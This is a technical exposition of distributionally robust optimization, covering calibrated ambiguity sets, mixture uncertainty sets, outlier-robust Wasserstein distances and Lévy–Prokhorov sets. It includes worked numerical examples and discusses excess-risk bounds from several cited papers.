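The calibration starts by splitting the data in two. The first part serves to fit a score $s(\xi)$ that grows as a point gets more unusual, such as its distance from the mean in units of the data's spread. The learner then computes the scores of the $m$ points in the second part. Let $F_m(t)$ be the share of these scores that are at most $t$. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ this share differs from the true probability by no more than

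$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

at every $t$ at once. The learner picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which $F_m(t)-r\ge 1-\gamma$ and takes $A$ to be the points that score at most $t$. Whenever the inequality holds, the true probability of $A$ is at least $F_m(t)-r$, and therefore at least $1-\gamma$. The words "at every $t$ at once" matter because the learner chooses the threshold after seeing the scores.

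With $m=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the allowance $r$ is 0.043, so the learner cannot certify a tail smaller than 4.3%. For $\gamma=0.05$, the region must include 993 of the 1,000 held-out points. Certifying a tail of 1% would take about 18,400 held-out points. The paper recommends setting $\gamma$ just above the smallest certifiable value, so that about ten held-out points fall outside.

Simpler rules do not give the same guarantee. A region of three standard deviations around the mean is bounded, but there is no general guarantee on how much probability mass it leaves out. Conformal prediction, which uses a similar threshold on held-out scores, guarantees coverage of one future point on average over possible samples, but the method here needs a guarantee for the specific region built from the observed sample.

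Let $\hat P_A$ be the nominal distribution restricted to $A$ and rescaled. The learner minimizes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_A}[\ell(\theta,\xi)]+\varepsilon\,\sup_{\xi\in A}\ell(\theta,\xi),$$

which is finite for any loss that is bounded on $A$. The largest loss often has a closed form. If the loss is $|a\cdot\xi+b|$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model, and $A$ is an ellipsoid with centre $\mu$, shape matrix $\Sigma$ and threshold $t$, then

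$$\sup_{\xi\in A}|a\cdot\xi+b|=|a\cdot\mu+b|+t\,\|\Sigma^{1/2}a\|_2.$$

The last term penalizes large weights, as a Wasserstein ball does, but more heavily in directions where the data vary more. The whole problem becomes a linear or second-order cone program, which standard software solves quickly.

The shape of the region determines which points the adversary can produce. In regression, a joint ellipsoid around the features and labels is narrow and lies along the fitted relation, so the adversary cannot produce points that violate it. The paper therefore recommends separate regions for the features and the label. Each has its own tail allowance, and the allowances must sum to at most $\gamma$.

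The degree of caution depends on the size of the region as well as on $\varepsilon$, even if the learner knows the true distribution. Suppose demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the loss is squared error, and the region runs from 0 to the point that demand exceeds with probability $\gamma$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the learner's estimate is 0.9 times the mean within the region plus 0.1 times the top of the region. For $\gamma=0.05$, the region ends at 3.0 and the estimate is 1.06. For $\gamma=0.01$, it ends at 4.6 and the estimate is 1.32, and for $\gamma=0.001$, it ends at 6.9 and the estimate is 1.58.

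A learner can also mix a bad distribution with each distribution in another uncertainty set, rather than with the observed distribution alone. For example, if that set contains every mixture of several demographic groups, the objective becomes $1-\varepsilon$ times the highest average loss of any group plus $\varepsilon$ times the largest loss in the region. The first term protects against changes in the groups' proportions, and the second against changes that the grouping does not capture.

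### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the deployment distribution is $P_{\text{test}}=(1-\varepsilon^*)P+\varepsilon^* H$, where $\varepsilon^*$ is the actual contamination fraction and $H$ the actual contaminant. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{in}}$ be the share of the deployment mass inside $A$ that comes from $H$. Let $\varepsilon_c$ be the smallest fraction of contamination that turns $\hat P_A$ into the true distribution restricted to $A$. The two combine into an effective fraction $\varepsilon_{\text{eff}}=1-(1-\varepsilon_c)(1-\varepsilon_{\text{in}})$. For a nonnegative loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $\theta$ at once,

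$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{test}}}[\ell]\le(1-\varepsilon_{\text{eff}})\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_A}[\ell]+\varepsilon_{\text{eff}}\sup_{\xi\in A}\ell+M_k(\theta)\,\big((1-\varepsilon^*)\gamma+\varepsilon^*H(A^c)\big)^{1-1/k}.$$

Here $M_k(\theta)=(\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{test}}}[\ell^k])^{1/k}$ for some $k>1$, and $H(A^c)$ is the share of the contaminant outside $A$. The bracket in the last term is an upper bound on the deployment mass outside $A$, and Hölder's inequality converts it into a bound on the loss there.

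As a test, suppose the training data are clean draws of −1 and +1, $A$ is the interval from −1 to +1, and 5% of the deployment data equal 100. With $k=2$ and the estimate at 0, the bound on the expected squared loss is 501.0, only 0.05 above the true value of 500.95. But 500 of the bound comes from the tail term, which the learner does not minimize. The learner could not compute this term from the training data, because it depends on $\varepsilon^*$, on where the contaminant falls and on a moment of the deployment loss. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* acknowledges this and calls the theorem a structural decomposition. The paper chooses $\varepsilon$ by validation, since clean training data carry no information about later contamination.

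The theorem also assumes $\varepsilon_c<1$, which fails if the true distribution is continuous and the nominal one is the empirical distribution, a natural choice. In that case $\varepsilon_c=1$, for the same reason that a KL ball around the data excludes every continuous distribution. A smooth model fitted to the data can satisfy the assumption.

### A bad part that stays near the data

A Wasserstein ball can also keep the bad distribution within bounds. The set then contains

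$$(1-\beta)\hat P_n+\beta Q,\qquad W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho,$$

where $\beta$ is the mixing weight, and the learner minimizes

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell(\theta,\xi)]+\beta\sup_{W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)].$$

At $\beta=0$ the method is empirical risk minimization, and at $\beta=1$ it is ordinary Wasserstein DRO. The order $p$ still has to suit the loss, because if the worst-case expected loss is infinite, the objective is infinite for any $\beta>0$.

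Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023), in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, arrive at this objective from Bayesian statistics. A standard prior over distributions, the Dirichlet process, leads to a weighted average of the empirical distribution and a prior guess. The guess has weight $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of belief in it and $n$ is the number of observations. With $\alpha = 10$ and $n = 90$, the weight is 0.1. Because a good guess is hard to find, they replace it with the worst distribution in a ball, which they then centre on the empirical distribution.

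Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, allow any uncertainty set in place of the ball. They prove that each mixture set contains those for smaller $\beta$ exactly when the original set contains the line segment between the empirical distribution and each of its other members. Wasserstein balls have this property. For each fixed $\theta$ the objective is linear in $\beta$, so its minimum over $\theta$ is concave in $\beta$. The optimal worst-case loss therefore rises fastest when $\beta$ is small, and reaching the midpoint between its values at $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ usually requires a $\beta$ below one half.

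### Consistency and finite samples

The objective is the average loss plus $\beta$ times the gap between the worst-case and the average loss. If that gap stays bounded and $\beta$ goes to zero as the sample grows, the added term vanishes. Tsang and Shehadeh prove that, under standard conditions, the optimal value and the chosen models then converge to the true ones, even if the radius doesn't shrink. Wang and colleagues assume that $\beta$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$, as $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$ does. The estimated optimal value then has the same normal limit as in empirical risk minimization, so the added term has no effect at the scale of sampling error.

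The weight and the radius also have much the same effect in large samples. For many sets, the worst-case loss exceeds the average loss by an amount roughly proportional to some power $\rho^a$ of the radius. Tsang and Shehadeh show that the limiting distribution of the optimal value depends on the product $\beta\rho^a$. If the product is much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$, robustness does not affect the limit. If it equals $1/\sqrt n$, the limit shifts by a fixed function, and if it is much larger, the robust part dominates the error. All these theorems assume clean, independent draws from the true distribution.

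Guarantees for a fixed sample need a new argument because the bound for an ordinary ball relies on the ball containing the true distribution. For $\beta<1$, both the mixture set and the set with arbitrary contamination contain no continuous distributions.

Wang and colleagues average two upper bounds on the true loss. The first is the worst-case loss over the ball, which is a valid bound if the ball contains the true distribution. The second is the average loss on the sample plus an allowance for sampling error, which is a valid bound with high probability. Any weighted average of two upper bounds is also an upper bound, but it is never lower than the smaller of the two, so a learner who only wanted the tightest bound would not mix.

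Tsang and Shehadeh bound the probability that some model's true loss exceeds its estimated loss by more than a margin $\delta$. Let $\alpha_1(\delta)$ bound this probability for plain averaging and $\alpha_2(\delta)$ for the full robust objective. For any $s$ between 0 and $\delta$, the probability for the mixture is at most

$$\alpha_1\Big(\frac{s}{1-\beta}\Big)+\alpha_2\Big(\frac{\delta-s}{\beta}\Big),$$

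because an overrun of $\delta$ requires the averaging part to contribute more than $s$ or the robust part more than $\delta-s$. Choosing $s=(1-\beta)\delta$ gives $\alpha_1(\delta)+\alpha_2(\delta)$. If both terms fall exponentially with the sample size, so does the sum. Tsang and Shehadeh suggest that a well-chosen $\beta$ might give a better bound than either extreme, but they leave finding that weight to future work.

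### Can the learner know the weight that removes bias?

Both papers claim that some $\beta$ makes the estimated optimal cost unbiased. Empirical risk minimization underestimates the true optimal cost on average, because it picks the model that happens to do best on the sample. The worst-case cost over a large enough ball overestimates it. The mixture's expected value changes continuously between these two estimates as $\beta$ goes from 0 to 1, so it must equal the true optimal cost for some $\beta$.

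For 100 clean draws of −1 and +1 under squared loss, the best possible expected loss is 1, but the average loss at the sample mean is only 0.99 in expectation. With a $W_2$ ball of radius 1, the mixture's optimal value is $S^2+\beta(2S+1)$, where $S$ is the root mean squared error at the sample mean. Its expectation is about $0.99+2.99\beta$, so $\beta=0.0033$ removes the bias. If the radius were 0.001, even the full robust value would average only 0.992, and no weight $\beta$ would remove the bias. This violates Tsang and Shehadeh's condition that the robust value must on average be at least the true optimal expected loss.

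The calculation used the true distribution. If the data have variance $\sigma^2$ instead of 1, the weight is

$$\beta=\frac{\sigma^2/n}{2\rho\,\mathbb{E}[S]+\rho^2},$$

and $\sigma^2$ is the optimal cost that the learner wants to estimate. This example does have a way out. If the learner sets the radius equal to $S$, the mixture's value is $(1+3\beta)S^2$, and $\beta=1/(3(n-1))$ makes it unbiased for every distribution with finite variance. But this only reproduces the textbook correction that divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when estimating a variance.

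Neither paper gives a formula for the weight under general losses. Wang and colleagues say that the weight is hard to find and suggest tuning it with resampling methods such as the bootstrap. Tsang and Shehadeh prove that any weight between zero and the unbiased one gives a bias no larger than that of plain averaging. They also show that, for sets that do not shrink as the sample grows, the unbiased weight is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ under suitable conditions, and of smaller order if the best model is unique. A small weight is therefore a sensible default, but the rate does not determine the exact weight for a given sample size, such as 100 observations.

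Making the estimated cost unbiased does not improve the model either. In the example, the learner picks the sample mean at every $\beta$, so its expected excess risk is always 0.01. Wang and colleagues, however, use "expected excess risk" to mean the bias of the estimated cost, so their claim that some $\beta$ makes it zero is not about the quality of the chosen model.

### When a mixture differs from a smaller ball

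A simpler alternative to mixing is to keep the ordinary ball and shrink its radius. To compare the two, let $V(t)$ be the worst-case loss when the adversary has a transport budget of $t$, so that a ball of radius $\rho$ gives $V(\rho^p)$ and $V(0)$ is the average loss on the data. The mixture gives

$$(1-\beta)V(0)+\beta V(\rho^p).$$

A transport plan from the data to any member of the mixture set can leave a share $1-\beta$ of the mass in place and move only the rest. The transport cost is at most $\beta\rho^p$, so a ball of radius $\beta^{1/p}\rho$ contains the whole set, as an inequality in Tsang and Shehadeh implies. If outcomes can lie anywhere, no smaller ball is sure to contain it, because the bad distribution may have a little mass very far from the data. The worst case over the enclosing ball is $V(\beta\rho^p)$.

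The function $V$ is concave because an adversary can follow one plan with part of the mass and another with the rest. The mixture's worst case is therefore never higher than the enclosing ball's, and the two are equal exactly when $V$ is a straight line between 0 and $\rho^p$. Mixing thus lowers the worst case when extra budget brings the adversary diminishing returns.

With $W_1$ and a convex loss whose steepest slope in the data is $\zeta$, there are no diminishing returns. Kuhn and colleagues show that, if outcomes can lie anywhere, the worst case is the average loss plus $\rho\zeta$. The mixture then gives

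$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell]+\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell]+\rho\zeta\big)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell]+\beta\rho\zeta,$$

which is the worst case over an ordinary ball of radius $\beta\rho$. A weight of 0.1 with a radius of 1 is the same as a radius of 0.1, for every model. The second parameter is redundant.

The equality can fail if outcomes are bounded. Suppose they lie between 0 and 1, all the data are at 0, and the loss equals the outcome. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\rho=5$, the mixture's worst-case average loss is 0.1, because the bad tenth cannot exceed 1. A ball of radius 0.5 allows an average loss of 0.5. The equality can also fail in classification if the adversary can flip labels and each flip counts as a fixed distance, as in Wang and colleagues' tests.

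With $W_2$ and squared loss, returns do diminish. For a mean squared error of $S^2$, the mixture gives $(1-\beta)S^2+\beta(S+\rho)^2$ and the enclosing ball gives $(S+\sqrt\beta\rho)^2$. The ball's value is higher by $2S\rho(\sqrt\beta-\beta)$. For $S=1$ and $\rho=1$:

| Mixing weight β | Worst case, mixture | Radius of enclosing ball | Worst case, enclosing ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 1.21 |
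| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.32 | 1.73 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.71 | 2.91 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the mixture adds 0.30 to the nominal loss of 1 and the ball adds 0.73. The ball adds more because its adversary can spread the budget over all the points, and the first small movements raise the loss most per unit of budget, whereas the mixture's adversary has to use the budget on a tenth of the mass.

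The difference also affects the chosen model. Let $x$ be −1 or +1 with equal probability, let $y$ equal $x$ plus noise of variance 1, and let the adversary move only $x$. With unlimited data and no robustness, the learner finds the true slope of 1. The mixture with $\beta=0.1$ and $\rho=1$ gives a slope of 0.83 and an excess risk of 0.03. The enclosing ball gives a slope of 0.67 and an excess risk of 0.11, and the full ball of radius 1 gives a slope of zero.

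But an ordinary ball of radius 0.168 also gives a slope of 0.83, and this is no accident. For linear regression with squared loss, $W_2$ and an adversary who moves only the features, the mixture objective is $(1-\beta)S^2+\beta(S+\rho\|w\|)^2$, where $S$ now depends on the weights $w$ and $\|\cdot\|$ is the dual norm from the penalty formula. At the weights that minimize it, a small change in $w$ has the same effect, up to scale, as it would have on $S+\rho'\|w\|$, with

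$$\rho'=\beta\rho\,\frac{S+\rho\|w\|}{S+\beta\rho\|w\|}.$$

Both objectives are convex, so the same weights minimize both, and $S+\rho'\|w\|$ is the objective for an ordinary ball of radius $\rho'$. Some ordinary ball therefore yields every model that the mixture can produce, so a learner who tunes the radius on validation data gains no new linear models by also tuning $\beta$. The mixture does change the worst-case loss that the learner reports and the model that a given radius and $\beta$ produce.

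### A known regime and an uncertain one

The case for mixing is stronger when the two parts of the mixture have different centres. *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity* considers an investor who has ample data on normal markets and very little on crises. The set contains

$$(1-\beta)P_N+\beta P_S,\qquad W_2(P_S,P_{S_0})\le\rho,\qquad |\beta-\beta_0|\le h.$$

$P_N$ is the known distribution of returns in normal times, $P_{S_0}$ is a rough model of returns in a crisis, and the crisis weight $\beta_0$ is uncertain by up to $h$. The paper suggests a rough estimate of $\beta_0=0.075$, based on three crashes in 40 years. One crash more or fewer would make it 0.10 or 0.05, so $h=0.025$ is a modest allowance.

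A Wasserstein ball around the nominal mixture can contain this set, but it treats the two regimes alike. Suppose the outcome is 0 in normal times and about 10 in a crisis, with $\rho=1$ and a crisis weight between 0.05 and 0.10. Under squared loss, predicting 0 has a nominal expected loss of $0.075\times10^2=7.5$. The worst case over the structured set has a crisis weight of 0.10 and a crisis outcome of 11, which gives an expected loss of $0.10\times11^2=12.1$.

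The enclosing ball must include that worst case. Reaching it from the nominal mixture means moving 2.5% of the mass from 0 to 11 and 7.5% from 10 to 11, a mean squared distance of $0.025\times121+0.075\times1=3.1$, so the radius must be 1.76. The worst case over this ball is $(\sqrt{7.5}+1.76)^2=20.2$. It occurs when the crisis weight stays at 0.075 and the crisis outcome moves to 16.4, although the investor had ruled out an average error of more than 1 in the crisis model. The radius is this large mostly because of uncertainty about how often crises occur, but in the worst case all of it goes to making them more severe.

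Mixing can help here even with $W_1$ and a loss of limited slope. Suppose the investor knows the distribution in each of the two regimes but not the regimes' weights. This uncertainty doesn't affect a portfolio with the same expected loss in both regimes. A $W_1$ ball that covers the same uncertainty must have a radius proportional to the distance between the regimes, so the penalty it puts on the portfolio grows with that distance.

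The investor in the paper minimizes the variance of the portfolio's return minus a multiple of its mean. Variance is the smallest expected squared deviation from a constant $a$, which turns the problem into one with squared loss. For portfolio weights $w$ and a crisis model with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the largest expected squared deviation in a crisis is

$$\Big(\rho\|w\|_2+\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w+(w^\top\mu-a)^2}\Big)^2.$$

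For a fixed radius, the objective is linear in $\beta$, so the worst crisis weight is always at one end of its range. The paper also lets the radius vary with the weight, and then the worst weight can lie between the ends. As the radius grows, the term $\rho\|w\|_2$ dominates the objective. If the investor cannot sell short, the portfolio converges to equal holdings of every asset, regardless of their returns in the data.

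The structured set requires more knowledge than a ball does. The investor must separate normal periods from crises, describe a typical crisis and set bounds on how often one occurs. With three crashes on record, each of these is largely a judgment.

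## The case for one set that allows both small shifts and outliers

To cover outliers, a Wasserstein ball must grow with their distance, while a mixture set makes little allowance for small errors in the rest of the data. For data with both outliers and small errors, Nietert and colleagues proposed a set in 2023 that separately allows small shifts within a radius $\rho$ and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outliers.

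In this model, an adversary first moves the true distribution $P$ by at most $\rho$ in $W_p$ and then arbitrarily changes up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mass. The learner sees only the result, $P_{\text{obs}}$.

### Discarding the costliest mass before measuring

The outlier-robust Wasserstein distance ignores the share of mass that is most expensive to move:

$$W_p^\varepsilon(P,Q)=\inf_{P':\;\mathrm{TV}(P',P)\le\varepsilon}W_p(P',Q).$$

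In words, this is the smallest ordinary distance to $Q$ that can be reached by changing up to an $\varepsilon$ share of $P$. One can also remove an $\varepsilon$ share from each distribution, choosing the mass whose removal most reduces the distance, and compare what remains. The result is the same whether one alters $P$ or $Q$, so the order of the two corruptions does not matter.

In the running example, the robust distance between the observed and true distributions is 0, because changing the 5% of the mass at 100 recovers the true distribution. It would still be 0 if the outliers were at a million. If every good point also shifts up by 0.1, the robust distance is 0.095, since 95% of the mass moves by 0.1, while the ordinary $W_1$ distance is 5.1.

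This is not a true distance, because two different distributions can be at distance zero. The triangle inequality also holds only if the discarded fractions add up:

$$W_p^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}(P,R)\le W_p^{\varepsilon_1}(P,Q)+W_p^{\varepsilon_2}(Q,R).$$

### Why the set also needs a limit on spread

If a distance ignores 5% of the mass, an adversary can place that 5% anywhere. Even at $\rho=0$, the distributions within robust distance $\rho$ of the data form a total variation ball, and the worst-case squared loss over that ball is infinite.

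Nietert and colleagues therefore admit only distributions from a class $\mathcal G$ that the learner considers plausible for clean data:

$$\mathcal U=\{Q\in\mathcal G:\;W_p^\varepsilon(P_{\text{obs}},Q)\le\rho\}.$$

Their main choice for $\mathcal G$ is the class of distributions whose variance is at most 1 in every direction.

This limit also separates the outliers from the good data. The true distribution in the running example has variance exactly 1, and keeping even 0.001% of the mass at 100 would add 0.1 to the variance, which would exceed the limit. With $\rho=0$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the adversary must therefore use almost the whole budget to remove outliers, which leaves the good points where they are. It can move the removed 5% only to places that keep the variance within the limit, so the means of the set's members range from −0.051 to 0.051. The learner who minimizes the worst-case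 squared loss picks 0, the correct answer, and reports a worst-case loss of 1.003. With the ordinary ball of radius 22.1, the learner picked 5 and reported 1,932.

The result depends on a sensible limit on spread. The observed data have a standard deviation of 21.8, so a learner who allowed that much spread would admit the observed distribution with all its outliers.

### From the set to a bound on excess risk

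As with an ordinary ball that contains $P$, the excess risk of the learner's choice $\hat\theta$ is at most the gap between the worst-case loss and the true loss of the best model $\theta^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\hat\theta,\xi)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta^*,\xi)]\;\le\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta^*,\xi)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta^*,\xi)].$$

Every $Q$ in the set is close to $P$ once we remove a $2\varepsilon$ share from each. Both lie within robust distance $\rho$ of the observed data, so $W_p^{2\varepsilon}(Q,P)\le2\rho$ by the triangle inequality.

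The removed mass could still be anywhere, and this is where the proof uses the class $\mathcal G$. Define its resilience $\tau_p(\mathcal G,\varepsilon)$ as the greatest ordinary distance by which deleting an $\varepsilon$ share and rescaling can move any member. Going from $Q$ to its trimmed version costs at most $\tau_p(\mathcal G,2\varepsilon)$, and so does going from the trimmed version of $P$ back to $P$. Between the two trimmed versions the distance is at most $2\rho$, adjusted for rescaling. Altogether,

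$$W_p(Q,P)\le\frac{2\rho}{(1-2\varepsilon)^{1/p}}+2\tau_p(\mathcal G,2\varepsilon).$$

Nietert and colleagues print $1-\varepsilon$ in the denominator where their lemmas give $1-2\varepsilon$, but this affects only the constant. If the best model's loss has slope at most $L$ as a function of the data, then by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality its expected losses under two distributions differ by at most $L$ times the $W_1$ distance between them. The bound does not depend on the slopes of the other models' losses.

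A short calculation gives the size of the resilience. In $d$ dimensions, a distribution with variance at most 1 in every direction has a mean squared distance from its centre of at most $d$. An $\varepsilon$ share of the mass at distance $r$ contributes $\varepsilon r^2$ to that average, so $r$ can be at most $\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$. Moving this share to the centre costs $\varepsilon r$, or at most $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$. The excess risk is therefore at most a constant times

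$$L\,\big(\rho+\sqrt{d\varepsilon}\big).$$

The location of the outliers does not appear in the bound. They matter only through the good data that they could be hiding.

Thinner tails shrink the outlier term. If the clean data are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, an $\varepsilon$ share of the mass lies no further out than about $\sqrt{d+\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, so the term becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{d+\log(1/\varepsilon)}$.

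The dimension matters less if the best model's loss depends on the data through only $k$ linear features. In linear regression, for example, the loss depends on $x$ and $y$ only through the number $y-w\cdot x$, so $k=1$. Nietert and colleagues prove that $k$ then replaces $d$, which gives $\sqrt{k\varepsilon}$. The learner solves the same problem as before and doesn't need to know the features in advance, because the worst-case loss of $\theta^*$ over the full set equals its worst-case loss over a projected set in $k$ dimensions.

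With $L=1$ and no constants, the outlier terms are:

| Assumption | $\varepsilon=0.05$, $d=10$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$, $d=10$ | $\varepsilon=0.05$, $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded covariance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 2.24 |
| Sub-Gaussian data | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Bounded covariance, loss with $k=1$ | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

These figures show how the terms scale, but they are not error guarantees. Using the explicit constants from the proofs raises the first entry from 0.71 to 8.9.

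For bounded covariance, no method can improve on the rate. In the proof of the lower bound, every point the learner observes is at the origin. Each point's coordinates are split into two halves, $x$ and $y$. Under one candidate for the true distribution, a $1-\varepsilon$ share of the mass is at the origin, and the rest is about $\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$ away and satisfies $y=-x$. Under another, the distant points satisfy $y=x$ instead. In either case the adversary can move the distant points to the origin, so the observed data are identical.

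The learner must choose between the losses $L\|x+y\|$ and $L\|x-y\|$. Each is zero under one candidate and of order $L\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ under the other, so whichever the learner chooses is wrong for one of the two candidates. A similar pair of candidates that differ by a shift of length $\rho$ gives the term $L\rho$. The same construction in $k$ dimensions shows that $\sqrt{k\varepsilon}$ is also the best possible rate for losses with $k$ features.

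Squared error has no maximum slope, so it needs a separate bound with $p=2$. Write $D$ for the bound on $W_2(Q,P)$ above, $G$ for the root mean square size of the gradient of the best model's loss under $P$, and $a$ for the fastest rate at which that gradient can change. The excess risk is then at most

$$G\,D+\tfrac12\,a\,D^2.$$

For data with bounded covariance, this bound does not shrink as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, because moving an $\varepsilon$ share of the data a distance of $\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$ always adds up to a $W_2$ shift of $\sqrt d$. For sub-Gaussian data, the outlier part of $D$ falls to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon(d+\log(1/\varepsilon))}$, which is 0.81 for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $d=10$.

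### How the adversary comes to discard the outliers

The set as defined is awkward to compute with, because the class of distributions with bounded variance is not convex. A point mass at 0 and a point mass at 10 both have variance zero, but an equal mixture of them has variance 25. Nietert and colleagues get around this by first estimating the centre of the clean data, $z_0$, and then limiting the mean squared distance from that fixed point:

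$$\mathbb{E}_Q\|\xi-z_0\|^2\le\sigma^2.$$

This constraint is linear in $Q$.

A coarse estimate of the centre is enough. In each coordinate, the learner drops the lowest third and the highest third of the values and averages the rest. In the running example this gives 0.15. If up to a third of the data is contaminated, the estimate is typically within about $\sqrt d+\rho$ of the true mean. An error of that size does not affect the rate, because $\sigma$ must be at least about $\sqrt d$ anyway.

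They also switch to a one-sided distance, in which the adversary deletes an $\varepsilon$ share of the observed data, then rescales and moves the rest. Deletion alone can undo contamination that only added bad points, but it cannot restore good points that were replaced, so in that case the radius needs an extra allowance of order $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ when $p=1$. With a finite sample, the radius must also cover sampling error.

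The dual has two prices, $\lambda_1$ for distance from the centre and $\lambda_2$ for movement:

$$\sup_{Q}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge0}\Big\{\lambda_1\sigma^2+\lambda_2\rho^p+\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}\Big[\sup_{\xi}\big(\ell(\theta,\xi)-\lambda_1\|\xi-z_0\|^2-\lambda_2\|\xi-\xi_i\|^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The inner supremum gives each data point $\xi_i$ a score, which is the most the adversary can gain from its mass, net of both penalties. The CVaR averages the highest $1-\varepsilon$ share of these scores because the adversary must work with a $1-\varepsilon$ share of the data and discards the points with the lowest scores.

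The discarded points can include the outliers. Suppose the centre is 0 and an outlier is at 100. The adversary can leave it there, with a penalty of $10{,}000\lambda_1$, or move it back among the good data, with a penalty of $100^p\lambda_2$. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both large enough, the outlier's score is low however large its loss, and it falls in the discarded share. An ordinary ball has no penalty for distance from the centre, so the adversary can leave the outlier in place without any penalty. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ and removing the limit on spread gives the ordinary dual.

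If the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions, the problem becomes a finite convex program that standard solvers can handle. The number of constraints is proportional to the sample size, so the program is slow to solve for large samples.

The earlier regression example, with a true slope of 1 and 5% of the observed points at $x=10$, $y=-100$, shows how the choice of set changes the fitted model. The smallest ordinary ball that contains the true distribution gave a slope of −0.1 and an excess risk of 1.2. Suppose instead that the adversary can delete 5% of the data, with $\rho=0$, and that distributions in the set must have a mean squared distance from the origin of at most 4, twice the true value. At most 0.02% of the mass can then remain at the outliers, and the learner picks a slope of 0.79, with an excess risk of 0.05.

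A looser limit of 9 lets more of the outliers back in, and the slope falls to 0.29. But moving the outliers further out now helps the learner. For outliers at $x=M$, $y=-M^2$, the mass that the limit allows shrinks in proportion to $1/M^4$, while the effect of each unit of mass on the slope grows only as $M^3$, so the slope approaches the true value of 1 as $M$ grows. This calculation used a rough idea of the clean data's spread, and it is disputed whether such a set can in general deal with outliers already in the training data.

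The bound for losses with $k$ features requires the learner to limit the spread in each direction separately, which turns the multiplier $\lambda_1$ into a matrix. It also requires a better estimate of the centre, with an error that does not grow with the dimension. Nietert and colleagues obtain this estimate by iterative filtering, which repeatedly finds a direction with unusually large variance and reduces the weight of the points responsible. Filtering needs a sample size roughly proportional to $d$, and the analysis covers only contamination that adds points. The term for local shifts also increases from $\rho$ to $\sqrt k\rho$.

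One could instead repair the distribution first and draw an ordinary Wasserstein ball around the result. If the repaired distribution is the member of $\mathcal G$ closest to the data in robust distance, the general excess risk bound is the same, but Nietert and colleagues know of no efficient way to find that member from a sample. Iterative filtering is efficient, but their bound for it is $\sqrt d\rho+\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ times the slope. Filtering removes points based on large variance in single directions, so it can use up its allowed removals on a few points that stick out one way and leave a cloud of bad points that extends moderately in every direction. In high dimensions such a cloud is far from the good data.

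### A limit on how far each point may move

A Wasserstein radius limits the average movement, so some points can move a long way if others stay put. Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, limit the movement of each point instead. A distribution $Q$ belongs to their set if some transport plan $\pi$ from the data to $Q$ moves at most an $\varepsilon$ share of the mass further than $\rho$:

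$$\inf_{\pi}\;\pi\big(\|\xi-\xi'\|>\rho\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

This is a Lévy–Prokhorov set, named after a classical metric in which a single number serves as both $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$. Each member comes from shifting every data point by at most $\rho$ and then replacing an $\varepsilon$ share of the points with anything. When $\rho=0$, the set is a total variation ball.

Each kind of set fits inside a suitably sized set of the other kind. Every member of the Lévy–Prokhorov set is within $W_p^\varepsilon$ distance $\rho$ of the data, since an average cannot exceed a maximum. In the other direction, if the average movement is at most 0.1, then by Markov's inequality at most 5% of the mass can move further than 2. Adding this to the 5% already treated as outliers, a robust $W_1$ set with $\rho=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ lies inside a Lévy–Prokhorov set that allows shifts of up to 2 and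 replacement of 10% of the mass.

The worst-case loss has a simple formula. Let $\ell^\rho(\theta,\xi)$ be the largest loss that a shift of at most $\rho$ can produce at $\xi$. Bennouna and Van Parys prove that

$$\sup_Q\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)]=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}\big[\ell^\rho(\theta,\xi)\big]+\varepsilon\,\sup_\xi\ell(\theta,\xi).$$

This is the formula for a total variation ball, with the inflated loss replacing the original loss in the CVaR. For ten equally likely losses from 1 to 10, a largest possible loss of 100 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the total variation ball gave 15.4. If a small shift can raise each loss by 0.5, the Lévy–Prokhorov set gives $0.9\times6.5+0.1\times100=15.85$. Computing this value takes little more than sorting the inflated losses.

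The last term is finite because Bennouna and Van Parys assume that outcomes lie in a closed and bounded range, which is their only restriction on the true distribution. Under their assumptions, the set contains exactly the distributions that could have produced the observed data, so any other method that always gives a valid upper bound on the expected loss must give one at least as high.

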